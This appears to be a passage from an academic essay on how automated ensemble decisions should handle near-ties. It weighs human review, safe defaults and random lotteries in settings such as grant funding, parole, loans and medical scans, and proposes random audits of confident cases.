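Abstention takes up reviewers' time and makes people wait, including many whose automatic decision was already correct. In the income task, ensembles of ten models sent 28% of cases to review, and about 63% of those reviews were unnecessary. Random choice saves that time. Goldberg and colleagues quote Britain's Metascience Unit, which argues that panel members can "agree to disagree" about proposals near the funding line and leave the choice to chance. But a random draw disadvantages whoever loses it, sometimes a candidate who scored slightly higher than the winner.

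A lottery works well when near-equal candidates compete for something scarce, such as research grants or the last few places at a university. It is a poor way to settle a question that someone could answer by looking more closely. If a scan might show a tumour, a second test is far better than a lottery, and a missed tumour and a false alarm are not equally harmful. A lottery is also unsuitable where the law entitles a person to reasons based on their own case.

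Review is unsuitable when there is no time for it or when the reviewer has no information beyond what the models used. A driverless car can't wait for someone to identify a traffic sign, so it needs a safe default such as slowing down. A prisoner seeking parole stays in prison while waiting for a review, so abstention works as a temporary refusal. Review suits loan applications better, because an officer can ask for a missing payslip. If the officer still can't separate two applicants and there is money for only one, choosing between them at random is a reasonable last step.

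Instead of using a fixed cutoff for review, a lender could make the chance of review rise gradually as the gap shrinks. Giving confident cases a small chance of review too would help find errors that all members share, which neither a near-tie rule nor a lottery can detect. On the Bank data, about 8% of the labels that the 100 models accepted without review were wrong, so checking 500 of those at random would find about 42 errors.
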